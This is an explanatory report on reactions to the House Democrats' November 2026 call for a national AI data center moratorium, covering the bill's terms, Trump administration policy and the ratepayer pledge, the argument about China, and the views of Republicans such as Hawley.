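# Reactions to the House Democrats' November 2026 call for a national data center moratorium

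## What did House Democrats call for in November 2026?

On 17 November 2026, two weeks after the Democratic Party won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for a national halt to new AI data centers until Congress has regulated AI. They asked Congress to pass the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (the moratorium bill), which had been in committee for months. An AI data center is a building with its own cooling and power supply, full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The speed at which technology companies were building these centers became a national political dispute in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Government Technology reports that residents complain of rising electric bills, excessive water use and constant noise.

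A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity that lasts until a set date or until some condition is met. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) defines a data center moratorium as "a temporary legal pause on construction, approval or expansion". New York's pause of July 2026, which Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026) covered as a shock to the industry, runs for one year. The moratorium bill sets no end date, so its halt would last until the bill's conditions are met.

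Two other terms come up constantly in the debate. Permitting means the government reviews and approvals that a power line, pipeline, power plant or large building needs before construction can start. It is the subject of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the Senate passed two days after the press conference and the House passed on 1 December. A ratepayer is a household or business that pays a utility's regulated electricity prices. Utilities generally spread the cost of new lines and power plants over all their customers, so when a utility builds for one very large customer, the others may pay for part of the work. Critics call this cost-shifting, and much of the anger at data centers is about it.

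### The press conference

Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, hosted the event outside the Capitol. The fullest account is *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), by Shauneen Miranda of the news service States Newsroom, which ran in the Times Republican, an Iowa newspaper. Miranda names two sitting members and two members-elect who took part alongside advocates.

Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who had backed the House bill since its introduction, demanded "an immediate change to the status quo" and said that on AI "the president and the White House are asleep at the switch". He also accused "big tech oligarchs" of poisoning the water, driving up energy costs and displacing jobs, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026). Chellie Pingree of Maine talked mostly about cost. She said data centers strain the grid,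 dirty the air and water, and add to energy prices that are "already sky high in places like Maine". Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, who both take their seats in January, also called for a moratorium.

The two sitting members matter more than two members usually would because of the posts they are likely to hold next year. McGovern is the ranking member of the House Rules Committee, meaning the senior member from the minority party. A ranking member usually becomes chair if the party wins the majority. The Rules Committee decides when most major bills come to the House floor, how long members debate them and which amendments they may offer, so its chair can help a bill they favor. By custom, though, the committee works for the party's leaders, and McGovern could hardly bring the moratorium bill to a vote against their wishes.

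Pingree is the top Democrat on the Appropriations subcommittee that writes the annual spending bill for the Interior Department, which manages a great deal of federal land. Times Republican describes her as in line to chair the subcommittee. It does not write the budget of the Energy Department, which would enforce the moratorium.

The speakers complained mostly about local, material problems such as power bills, water, air and jobs. The bill they were promoting has a wider target, and a guarantee of stable power bills would meet only one of its many conditions. Its opening findings, which have no legal force, are a series of warnings about AI itself, many of them from people who build or finance it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimates a 10 to 20 percent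 chance that AI will "wipe us out". Only one finding concerns electricity, and it describes a data center that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much power as the city of New Orleans.

### What the moratorium bill would do

The House version, H.R. 9442, has the same operative wording as S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

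Coverage comes first in the text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) treats everything on one site, or on connected sites, as a single data center if one owner or operator controls it. A developer could not escape by dividing a campus into small buildings. Such a site falls under the bill if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the text leaves undefined. It also falls under the bill, whatever its purpose, if it passes a physical test with two parts:

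- its maximum power capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes;
- its design either delivers 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack, or cools the hardware with liquid.

A plain-language summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), paraphrases the 20-kilowatt threshold as "high-performance server racks". The physical test doesn't mention AI, so a large liquid-cooled site that runs ordinary business software or mines cryptocurrency would seem to count. The "at scale" wording could also cover an AI site well below 20 megawatts, and developers would probably have to wait for a court or the Energy Department to say where the line is.

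Under the bill, construction and upgrading of data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. This covers more than the "new" data centers that supporters usually speak of and that the bill's official title mentions. "Proceed" would stop work already under way, with no exception for half-finished buildings or for developers who have every permit. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, states explicitly that the halt also applies to expansions of existing data centers. "Upgrading" may be broader still. Because the bill's definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, a company that replaces old servers in an otherwise unchanged building might be breaking the law. Data centers already in operation could keep running as they are.

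The halt would end only after Congress enacts one or more further laws. Those laws would have to ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and to share the wealth of the large technology companies with the public.
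- Any data center that a company builds or upgrades afterwards does not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It receives no government subsidy and creates union jobs with strong labor standards, and the affected communities have the power to approve or reject it.

The moratorium would continue until one of the laws expressly stated that it was over, even if Congress had done everything else on the list.

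Requiring approval before release, based on proof that a product is "safe and effective", is close to how the United States regulates medicines and would itself be a major statute. No single law could plausibly guarantee that AI will not displace jobs. Taken literally, the conditions might never be met. But one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later majority could pass a short act ending the moratorium without meeting them. The conditions are best understood as a statement of what the sponsors want in exchange for lifting the moratorium.

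The moratorium would put pressure on companies because it is hard to pass any law through Congress. Once the halt was law, lifting it would take another act, with the usual majorities and the president's signature. Companies that now benefit when Congress fails to legislate on AI would then have a strong reason to want it to succeed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also favors a federal moratorium, but wants a "time-bound" one that covers approval as well as construction. A fixed end date would remove most of that pressure, along with the risk that the halt could never be lifted.

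The Secretary of Energy would enforce the moratorium and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The text sets no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway. It says the Secretary "may" use these powers, so a Secretary who serves a president hostile to the moratorium might choose not to. The Secretary would, however, have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its financing, water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, job numbers, and agreements with utilities and governments. The report must include a certification that the data center has taken no federal, state or local subsidy, though the text sets no penalty for one that has.

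The last part of the bill, which tends to get little public discussion, covers exports. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit the export of chips, and of products that contain them, for use in AI data centers or in training and running AI models at scale. The ban would apply to every country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium in the United States. It would also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Few countries, if any, appear to have all of these laws, so the bill would come close to banning exports of American AI hardware worldwide, including to allies.

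The export section follows from the rest of the bill, because companies could otherwise ship the same chips abroad and build there. It also bears on a weakness in the findings, which cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as sympathetic to slowing down. Both had said they would support a slowdown if other countries slowed down too, and a halt in one country does not meet that condition. Cutting off chips to other countries would push them toward slowing down, at least while they depend on American suppliers.

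### From an advocacy letter to a House bill

The proposal began outside Congress in December 2025, when Food & Water Watch led a letter asking lawmakers for a national data center moratorium. About 230 environmental groups signed, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium* noted that the signatories came from the most progressive part of the movement and that center-left organizations did not join. Food & Water Watch blamed data centers for much of a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. It also cited their reliance on fossil fuels for 56 percent of their power and the risk of mass job losses.

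Mitch Jones, the group's managing director of policy and litigation, told E&E News that groups fighting data centers on the ground preferred a common national demand to separate local and state battles. The AI Now Institute gives an economic reason for a national halt. A developer who meets resistance can move to the next district, as one did when a project moved from Memphis across the state line, where the same people still breathed the same air. And a data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for all customers in the utility's service region, including people who had no vote on it. This is a good argument for rules that cover a wide area, but it does not by itself show that the rule should be a halt, since a federal law on who pays for grid connections would also apply in both states.

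Congress was slow to respond. At first only Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, took up the idea. In March, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* that a handful of other lawmakers were joining him. "This doesn't mean we're anti-innovation," said Maxwell Frost, a Democratic representative from Florida. On 25 March Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the moratorium bill. Sanders introduced the Senate version the same day with no cosponsor, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

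Ocasio-Cortez filed the House version three months later, on 24 June, with nine cosponsors. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, because some provisions fall outside that committee's field, to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The export controls are the obvious reason for the second referral, which gives one more committee a chance to delay the bill.

By the end of August, five more Democrats had signed on. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking service, then listed 14 cosponsors. With Ocasio-Cortez, that made 15 of the 435 House members, none of them Republicans. The list did not include Pingree, who would speak for the bill in November, or Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the ranking member of Energy and Commerce. Pallone had called for a national moratorium the day the House bill appeared, according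 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026). The cosponsor list therefore understates support for a halt, though it is hard to tell by how much.

The bill has not advanced. The Energy and Commerce Committee was working over the summer on other measures about data centers and the power grid. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, that the committee was not considering a moratorium.

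### The election and the votes in Congress

On 3 November the Democrats won a landslide majority in the House and took control of the Senate. Data centers were a major campaign issue, and people also voted on 41 state and local ballot measures about them. Supporters of a moratorium saw the results as a mandate. Sanders wrote on X that most Americans want a data center moratorium and that there were "no more excuses", Newsweek reported on 13 November. Free Press Action, which campaigns on media and internet policy, started a petition in which it wrote that voters in red and blue states had found common ground against data centers.

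Local opposition to a data center, anger about a power bill, or a vote for a Democrat doesn't necessarily show support for a national halt, since each is also compatible with support for more limited measures. Few Democrats had signed the bill before the election, and signatures are the only available measure of support for a halt within the party.

Republicans still control the House, its committees and its floor schedule until the new Congress starts on 3 January 2027. Until then, the old members vote in what is called the lame-duck session. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs Energy and Commerce, the committee that has the moratorium bill. House members can force a bill out of committee with a petition, but that takes 218 signatures, more than the number of Democrats in the old House. Every bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, so Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would have to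 reintroduce theirs under new numbers and collect cosponsors again. Free Press Action evidently has this calendar in mind, since it addresses its own petition to "the Incoming Congress".

In the new Congress, a simple majority in each chamber could in principle send the bill to President Donald Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers and whose term runs until January 2029. He could veto it, and an override takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every seat is filled and everyone votes. No party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s, so an override would need nearly all Democrats and a large number of Republicans. From January, a Democratic House can also hold hearings on a moratorium, pass one to force senators to take a position, or drop it in exchange for a narrower measure in a spending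 bill that the president needs.

The press conference drew almost no recorded response, perhaps because the bill had so little chance of passing. There is at most one direct reply on record from the White House, congressional Republicans, the AI and data center industry, utilities and the Democrats who did not take part. On 18 November, *Daily on Energy*, a Washington Examiner newsletter, reported that Guthrie "remains firmly opposed" as the push for a pause gains support (Patteson and Merino, 2026). The newsletter's summary refers to the push in general and does not mention the press conference, so Guthrie may not have been responding to it. Other replies may exist in interviews or posts that drew little coverage. Most of these actors had already made their views on a national halt known in the eight months since Sanders introduced the bill, and some showed their positions through their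 actions in the two weeks after 17 November.

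## How has the White House answered?

The White House does not appear to have replied directly, on record, to the 17 November press conference, whether through President Trump, a spokesperson, or any official in charge of AI or energy. The lack of a public veto threat means little, because administrations usually make such threats when a bill is about to reach the floor, and the moratorium bill has never left committee.

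Trump came closest to replying three days later, at a news conference on 20 November. He urged Americans to welcome data centers and demand money from the developers, saying "make them pay your community, but don't shut them off." The Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) notes that he had made the same point before the midterms. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) quotes him promising that host communities would make a lot of money and pay lower taxes, and that electricity prices would fall because the companies would build their own power supply. Neither account reports him mentioning the House Democrats or their bill.

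He was addressing towns and counties, which can often block a project through zoning, not Congress. His advice assumes that a community can refuse a project, since a developer has little reason to pay a town that can't. Under the moratorium bill, construction could not resume until communities had that power.

### Faster permits, federal land and public money

The administration had settled its policy on data centers long before the moratorium bill existed. On 23 July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the country ahead in AI. In the plan, it complained that environmental permitting and other regulations "make it almost impossible" to build digital infrastructure, according to the law firm White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*.

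Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day. The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives the full text. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, five times the moratorium bill's threshold. It also covers the power lines, gas turbines, chips and other equipment that such projects depend on. A project can qualify for help if, for example, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or it protects national security. The help takes several forms:

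- The Secretary of Commerce is to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.
- Agencies are to look for ways to exempt qualifying projects from detailed environmental study. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, the order presumes that the money alone does not trigger a study.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to change rules under the clean air and clean water laws to speed up permits. Wildlife agencies are to review ten years of common construction work at once instead of one project at a time.
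- The Interior and Energy departments are to offer federal sites to developers, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases.

This is nearly the opposite of the moratorium bill, which would stop such projects and later let them resume only without subsidies. The Energy Department offers sites under the order and would enforce the halt under the bill. Its secretary, Chris Wright, has been milder about opponents than the president has. Combs (2026), in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*, reported on 1 July that Wright hoped to win their "hearts and minds".

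A moratorium enacted by Congress would override the order. The order also speeds up only federal reviews, so a project with every federal permit can still fail if a county refuses to rezone the land. This is one reason Trump spends so much time trying to persuade communities.

In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework for AI. According to Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, it urged Congress to streamline permitting for data centers, avoid "open-ended" legal liability for AI companies and curtail the states' power to regulate. The framework came out the week before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, so it was not a response to them, but the two proposals conflict.

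### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On power bills the administration has a more specific answer, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Trump announced it in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, a month before the moratorium bill appeared. Seven companies signed it at the White House on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Under the pledge, they will:

- build, bring or buy the new power supply that their data centers need;
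- pay for all the new lines and other delivery equipment that serve them;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity;
- hire and train local workers;
- work with grid operators to make backup generators available when power is scarce.

The third promise addresses the risk that a data center will use less power than expected. Suppose a utility spends a billion dollars on a power plant and lines for one data center, and the company then closes the site or uses half the expected power. If the company pays only for what it uses, the utility may try to recover the remaining cost from its other customers. A company that has agreed to pay regardless of use carries that risk itself. A separate rate also helps regulators see which costs belong to the data center.

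If every company did all of this, data centers would cause little or no cost-shifting, and the complaint about bills would no longer justify a halt. Vice President JD Vance made this argument on 31 August. ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) quotes his guess that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher utility bills. He said companies should use the administration's deregulation to put power back into the grid, and that data centers would then be much less controversial. Vance gave no source for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints about water and noise.

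#### Can anyone enforce it?

The pledge makes a strong promise but has little legal force. Trump's proclamation of 4 March, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), says the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. It also declares that the pledge carries out "the national policy of the United States". But the companies are to negotiate their new rates "voluntarily", and the proclamation names no agency to monitor them, sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, and does not explain how to measure whether a particular data center had raised bills.

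Each promise could become binding separately, when a company signs a contract with a utility or a state regulator approves a special rate for data centers. The company then has to pay under ordinary contract or utility law. The protection a household gets therefore depends heavily on its state and utility. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, responded that its members had firsthand knowledge of these issues and saw a chance to expand talks it had already begun.

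Merino (2026) reported in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* that the administration held a signing event on 23 July to add nearly 200 of these other parties, including governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. Rowe (2026) wrote beforehand in *WATCH LIVE* that the White House expected to name 23 governors. EPA (2026) said in its announcement that the pledge would now cover 80 percent of all power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure presumably describes the reach of the utilities and states that signed, and it does not show how many data centers pay their full costs.

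The administration went further in one region in January 2026, when it reached an agreement with Mid-Atlantic governors about PJM, the power market that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. EPA says the agreement will bring in more than $15 billion of new power plants and cap what existing plants can earn in the market that pays them to be available. Data centers would have to pay for the plants built on their behalf, whether or not they use the power. The agreement came before the pledge and relies less on the goodwill of technology companies.

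A statute could settle the enforcement question nationally, but Congress had not passed one by the election. *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Ratepayer Protection Act had failed to pass the Senate. The House had already passed the bill, which was meant to protect consumers from data centers' energy costs. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reported that Senate Democrats argued it did not go far enough. BAAJA, which Trump praised at his November news conference, also deals with who pays.

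#### What moratorium supporters say about it

When Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill on 25 March, reporters asked her about the pledge. She said she would want the administration to succeed in lowering bills, "but people aren't feeling it. It's not working." The companies had signed the pledge only three weeks earlier, so it had had little time to work. Lack of trust may be the more lasting problem. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026) cited a survey in which 75 percent of American adults lacked confidence that developers would cover the cost of the infrastructure they need.

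Even a company that means to keep its promise can temporarily raise electricity prices if its data center connects before its new power plant is ready, because the data center competes with everyone else for the existing supply. Experts had warned that data centers were arriving much faster than new power capacity was likely to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *President Trump Issues ‘Rate Payer Protection Pledge’ Proclamation* (2026). A halt would avoid this timing problem, as would a rule barring a data center from connecting until its power supply is running.

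Most of the moratorium bill's conditions would remain unmet even if the companies kept every promise in the pledge. Cheaper electricity also would not address McGovern's complaint that the White House is neglecting AI.

### From "backwards and poor" to "make the deal"

Trump had attacked state pauses several times before the election. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed an order pausing new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write environmental standards. The next day Trump called it a "terrible decision" and told the state to reverse it immediately. He described data centers as "LIQUID GOLD" (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Hochul answered within hours that New Yorkers deserved more than scraps. Trump also said she opposed data centers for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump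 condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*).

Trump was gentler with Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who paused new projects in August. *President Trump Weighs in on Texas' Data Center Moratorium* (Bolt, 2026) reported on 18 August that Trump called that pause a mistake too. But he added, "I'm not taking positions", and said that other communities wanted the data centers and would get the money. That is an argument for letting each place decide and bear the loss if it refuses. It doesn't fit well with his demand that New York reverse its order at once, but it would also count against a national moratorium, which would stop construction in places that want it.

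Trump's best-known remark on data centers came in a social media post on 31 August, nine weeks before the election. He wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". If they wanted to be "successful and rich", with lower taxes and plenty of jobs, they should "let Data Reign". NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* judged that the post gave Democratic candidates an opening, and noted that some Republicans were trying to distance themselves from him on the issue.

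On 20 November Trump, who had earlier insulted these communities, told them to bargain. Only his tone had changed. He still promised lower taxes and more money, and he announced no new limit on construction in the United States. He also did not accept that data centers were the reason his party lost the election, saying that if he had been on the ballot, "it would have been a whole different story". The Associated Press expects tougher regulation of the industry after the midterms, but thinks Trump may stall any federal crackdown.

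### Would a halt help China?

The administration's main strategic objection to a halt is that it would help China. In his August post, Trump wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement". One argument is that American AI would slow down while Chinese AI did not. The other is that companies would build the same data centers abroad, so the United States would lose the jobs and the control without slowing AI.

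The United States starts with a large lead in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three quarters of the capacity of the world's AI supercomputers, against about 15 percent for China. The estimate is rough because it rests on a partial sample and predates the construction of the past year and a half. With a lead of about five to one, the length of a halt matters. If China doubled its capacity every year while the United States added none, the United States would still be ahead after one year, but China would catch up in a little over two.

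China might well grow more slowly than that, because American export controls limit its access to the best chips. But the moratorium bill would forbid upgrades as well as new buildings, so American companies could not compensate by putting better chips into their existing data centers. The China argument is therefore weak against a pause like New York's and much stronger against the bill, which has no end date.

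On 20 November Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, because otherwise "China will take all of them". He did not explain how, but he may have had in mind Chinese companies that use computers in third countries, since four days earlier his administration had issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). He gave no details of the tax and said he had not yet discussed it with his staff. Knox's *Trump says he won't allow data center construction outside of US* (2026) called the plan a major blow to several American partners.

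If the tax really kept American companies from building abroad, it would weaken the argument that a halt at home would push their projects overseas. The moratorium bill's ban on chip exports is meant to do the same thing, and it is the supporters' most direct reply to the argument about China. Trump wants to close off other countries so that companies build more in the United States, but the bill's sponsors want less building everywhere.

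Neither measure would stop China from building data centers with its own chips. Trump said at the same news conference that China "makes great chips too", but that the United States is ten years ahead in making them. If the lead is close to that long, Chinese chips could not soon replace American ones, and a pause would be less risky for the United States than he suggests. If it is much shorter, an export ban would delay China only briefly, and foreign customers cut off from American suppliers might turn to Chinese ones.

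Sanders also questions who would gain from winning the race. When he announced the bill in March, he said a moratorium would "give us time" to understand the risks of AI, and that billionaires were investing in AI to increase their own wealth and power. On this view, a faster build-out would not benefit most Americans until Congress decides how to share the gains. That would not reassure people who worry mainly about China's military or economic power, because China would gain on the United States during a halt however Congress used the time.

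## Where do Republicans outside the White House stand?

Republicans in Congress, the states and the conservative press disagreed about data centers well before the 17 November press conference. House committee leaders opposed a national halt, while several senators wanted a law requiring companies to pay for their own power. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a federal moratorium the week before the House Democrats did.

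Geography helps explain the split. About 75 percent of the data centers under construction and 80 percent of those in planning are in mainly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026), citing the firm Cleanview Research. Those states would lose the most investment under a national halt, but many of the residents who complain about nearby projects presumably vote Republican.

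### The opponents of a halt

Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee until January, still opposed a national moratorium, according to a one-line report of 18 November. A June statement from his spokesperson is a better guide to his thinking. It came after Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, surprised colleagues on 24 June by endorsing one. The spokesperson called the idea "not the answer" and argued that it risked "slowing innovation" in the competition with China, as Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. The spokesperson added that Republicans were trying to address constituents' "legitimate concerns".

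Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican on the same committee, said in June that AI was toothpaste that would not go back in the tube, and that the country could only choose between leading and ceding ground to China. He also said that ratepayers should not bear the costs. Evans was a sponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which a subcommittee approved by voice vote that day. The bill would require states to consider a standard under which large power customers pay the full cost of the new power plants and line upgrades they make necessary, but state regulators could reject it.

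This bill was the main Republican alternative to a halt until Senate Democrats blocked it in September. Earlier that month, Republican Senator Katie Britt of Alabama had urged Congress to turn Trump's voluntary pledge into law, according to *Britt* (Everett, 2026).

Other Republican senators saw less reason to hurry. Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, told Siegel and Portuondo in June that data center legislation was not a priority for him. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota thought Congress had "a little bit of a breather" because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, had just told grid operators to plan for the new demand. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, a member of the Senate leadership, liked the concept of the Ratepayer Protection Act and acknowledged "major pushback" against data centers.

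Trump's "backwards and poor" post in late August made things harder for the Senate leaders. Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers* describes the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, as looking for a Republican position separate from the president's. The left-leaning outlet judged that Trump had made it impossible for his party to seize a fairly easy bipartisan issue.

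Conservative commentators worried more about Republicans who gave in to the backlash. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans just fell for the Left's AI trap* (2026), an opinion article of 28 July, reduced the Democratic position to "Just stop building" and proposed producing more electricity, modernizing the grid and setting predictable rules instead. On 20 August, Pinsker (2026) argued in *Republicans Are Pandering to Data Center Hysteria* that these Republicans were helping China. A week later, in *Why Conservatives Shouldn't Fall For The Left's Data Center Scare Tactic*, Daniel Turner (2026) told the party not to run on messages from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. He called data centers private projects with private financing, essential for national security and good for the economy.

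Turner's point about private financing is only partly right. Private companies pay for most of the construction, but Trump's July 2025 order provides for federal support, and many states give tax breaks. Hawley objects to the build-out on those grounds, as could other conservatives who dislike subsidies.

All three articles predate the press conference by months. Gary Abernathy's column, *Political paralysis over data centers could lead to … trouble* (2026), came out on 21 November, four days after the press conference. Abernathy called data centers an "inextricable part of American life". He criticized political deadlock in general, so although the column addresses the same dispute, it is probably not a direct reply.

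Donald Trump Jr., the president's son and a partner in the investment firm 1789 Capital, spoke about the backlash at a business event in New York on the day of the press conference. He said "a lot of" it was "manufactured", but "that doesn't mean it's not real". He partly blamed AI founders who tell people that AI will rule the world and expect them to be thrilled, according to *Donald Trump Jr. signals investors underestimated AI pushback* (Lotz, 2026). His remarks were about investors and public opinion and were not a response to McGovern.

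### Hawley's moratorium

After the election, Hawley posted a list of things for Senate Republicans to do in the next six weeks, while they still had a majority. A "MORATORIUM on data centers" came second, between defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) broke the story on 11 November. A spokesperson explained that the moratorium would last "until Congress passes a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", according to VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page, which reprints the article.

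Like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, Hawley wants to stop construction and require Congress to pass a law to restart it. His only condition concerns power bills, which are one of many conditions in the moratorium bill. He has other complaints about AI, and Newsweek reported that he opened an investigation of OpenAI in July after an incident involving its AI agents, but he did not make the moratorium depend on those complaints.

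Even his single condition is unclear. Electricity rates rise for many reasons, including fuel prices, storms and the replacement of old lines, so no law could guarantee that they will never go up. A law could bar utilities from passing on costs that data centers cause, but regulators would then have to decide which costs those are. Neither the post nor the spokesperson's sentence specifies which buildings the halt would cover or whether work already under way would stop.

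Hawley came to this position gradually:

- In January he told Axios that Republicans should rally around keeping electricity rates down and protecting children from chatbots. He had already broken with many in his party by opposing efforts to block state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026).
- On 25 March, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, someone asked him about a moratorium. He predicted that without guarantees on power bills and water, residents would "start saying no to all of these data centers". St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026) does not quote him endorsing a halt.
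- In June he told Siegel and Portuondo that "there shouldn't be any more data center development" until the Ratepayer Protection Act had passed.
- In September he introduced the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, aimed at the special tax breaks that large technology companies get for building in low-income areas.

The June remark already amounted to a call for a conditional halt. By November he wanted stricter conditions for lifting it, because a standard that states may reject does not guarantee anything about rates.

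Hawley does not seem to have won over any other Republican senator. Two days after Merino's story, Newsweek named several possible allies but reported none who had joined him. Roger Marshall of Kansas came closest among the Republicans, but the moratoriums he had said in July he would "certainly support" were local. Jon Husted of Ohio had led the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate and had just lost his seat. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who often works with Hawley, had not called for a total halt. The economist Matt Hasan told the magazine that lawmakers who demand accountability from the industry are a different coalition from those prepared to stop construction nationally.

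The rest of Hawley's list made a deal with Democrats unlikely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so he would have needed votes from Democrats who already favored a halt, and few of them would have backed a package that also defunded Planned Parenthood. Thune would still have had to give a separate moratorium bill floor time in the last weeks of his majority. Hawley's post makes more sense as advice to his party about what to stand for after a defeat.

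### The GRID Act

Hawley's most detailed proposal is the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, S. 3852, which he and Blumenthal introduced in February. He first circulated the bill among colleagues as a way to write into law Trump's promise that data centers would not raise electricity bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The GRID Act is much stricter than the pledge that technology companies later signed. The pledge lets a company stay on the grid if it pays for the power and lines it needs. The act would require new data centers to use their own off-grid power sources and would give existing ones ten years to leave the grid, E&E News reported in March. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the rule for new sites applies from 20 megawatts of demand. The moratorium bill's physical test uses the same figure. Data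 centers would also have to disclose their current and expected utility use.

Keeping data centers off the grid has an advantage over cost rules. If a data center shares the grid, regulators must work out which part of a new line or power plant it made necessary, and companies and utilities can argue about the answer for years. Regulators do not have to do this for a data center with no grid connection, which also does not compete with households for power from existing plants.

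Operating off the grid also has costs. A separate site needs spare generators in case its main ones fail, and the grid would provide that backup more cheaply. Many developers would probably burn natural gas, and the extra demand could raise the price utilities pay for it. The ten-year rule could even raise some bills, because other customers might have to keep paying for lines and plants that a utility built partly for a data center that has left the grid.

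The GRID Act would let anyone with their own power supply build a data center, so it is not a moratorium. It would still delay many projects, because building a power plant can take longer than building the data center. Hawley had told the news outlet NOTUS, in an interview that Spotlight PA (2026) quotes, that the aim was a national standard under which data centers "have to supply their own power".

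### What Roberts and Bannon concluded from the election

Kevin Roberts is president of the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the Project 2025 policy plan. On 11 November he told Republicans at a post-election summit that they had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers. In his view the left had done "a brilliant job" politically by making the issue its own before Republicans could. He also complained that technology companies "have lorded over us" and believe they can force whatever they want on Americans. The quotations come from *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026), a 23 November newsletter article that links to the Financial Times for the summit.

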